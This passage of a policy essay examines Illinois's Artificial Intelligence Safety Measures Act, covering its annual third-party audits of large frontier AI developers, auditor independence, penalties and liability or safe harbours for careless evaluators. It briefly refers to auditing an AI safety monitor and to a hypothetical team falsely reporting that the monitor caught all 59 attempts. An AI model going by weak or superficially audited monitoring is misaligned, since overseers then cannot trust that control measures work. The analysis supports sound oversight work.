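Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315, which the House passed 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start later.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts that month will have little conduct under that requirement to examine. An annual audit may also come long after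 a model's release. If a developer releases a model in February and is audited the following January, customers will already have used the model for 11 months.

The standard of care requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise. Financial auditors know what the quoted phrase means, but Brundage and colleagues describe standards for outside AI assessment as nascent. The standard is flexible and doesn't specify a number of days or what an auditor should do if time runs out.

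The law firm Skadden says the audit covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes it more narrowly as an audit of the requirements for the safety framework. On either reading, the auditor checks compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, even if its monitor had serious faults.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. This is better access than many evaluators get now, but in a short audit the auditor would also need someone to explain the materials.

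Under the Illinois law, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The developer therefore still chooses and pays its auditor. Whether a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest could become important.

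The developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to a summary of the Act by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these penalties. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue, so a customer harmed after a careless audit would have to rely on another law.

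According to Crowell & Moring, neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law has a similar audit requirement. A 2025 version of California's AB 1405 bill proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would accept reports of misconduct. Enrolment would help people identify auditors and complain about them, but it would not show that an auditor was competent.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that neglected the outside assessment it had promised would not be breaking the law.

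### Suing a careless evaluator

Liability could give evaluators a reason to be careful even when nobody inspects them. It could also compensate people who relied on a false conclusion, which the other methods don't do. Its main drawback is that the possible damages may be far larger than the fee. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 for a review and has a 1% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit over it. The expected loss is $500,000, so the evaluator would do better to refuse the work. A non-profit might refuse even if the risk were much lower, since losing one lawsuit could force it to close.

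The evaluators who stay might protect themselves by adding so many caveats that their reports become useless. Late reviews would suffer first because they carry the greatest risk of a mistake, even though short checks can find real faults.

Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, which would legally protect auditing and safety research done in good faith, but only if auditors followed established best practices. They also aim to avoid a liability gap, in which people are harmed and nobody is held responsible.

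Best practice for hurried reviews is not yet established. If the safe harbour only required evaluators to follow common practice, and evaluators commonly accept a week for a review, it would protect the superficial checks it was meant to discourage. A body such as the proposed auditor of auditors could set the conditions for protection, but courts might have to decide cases before it existed.

A safe harbour for developers would be riskier. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let developers use certification by a state-approved private body as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. This might persuade more developers to seek outside review. But it would also make a certificate more valuable, giving developers an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier, as Gujarat's plants looked for lenient auditors.

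Fear of driving evaluators away is a reason to limit the damages careless ones must pay, but not to excuse them altogether. A law could cap damages for honest carelessness at a multiple of the fee, and remove the cap for evaluators who claim to have run tests they didn't. It could protect only evaluators who keep their working papers and disclose how long they had, what they took on trust and what they couldn't check. Under such a law, the team of four could be liable if, without reading the records, it had reported that the monitor caught all 59 attempts.
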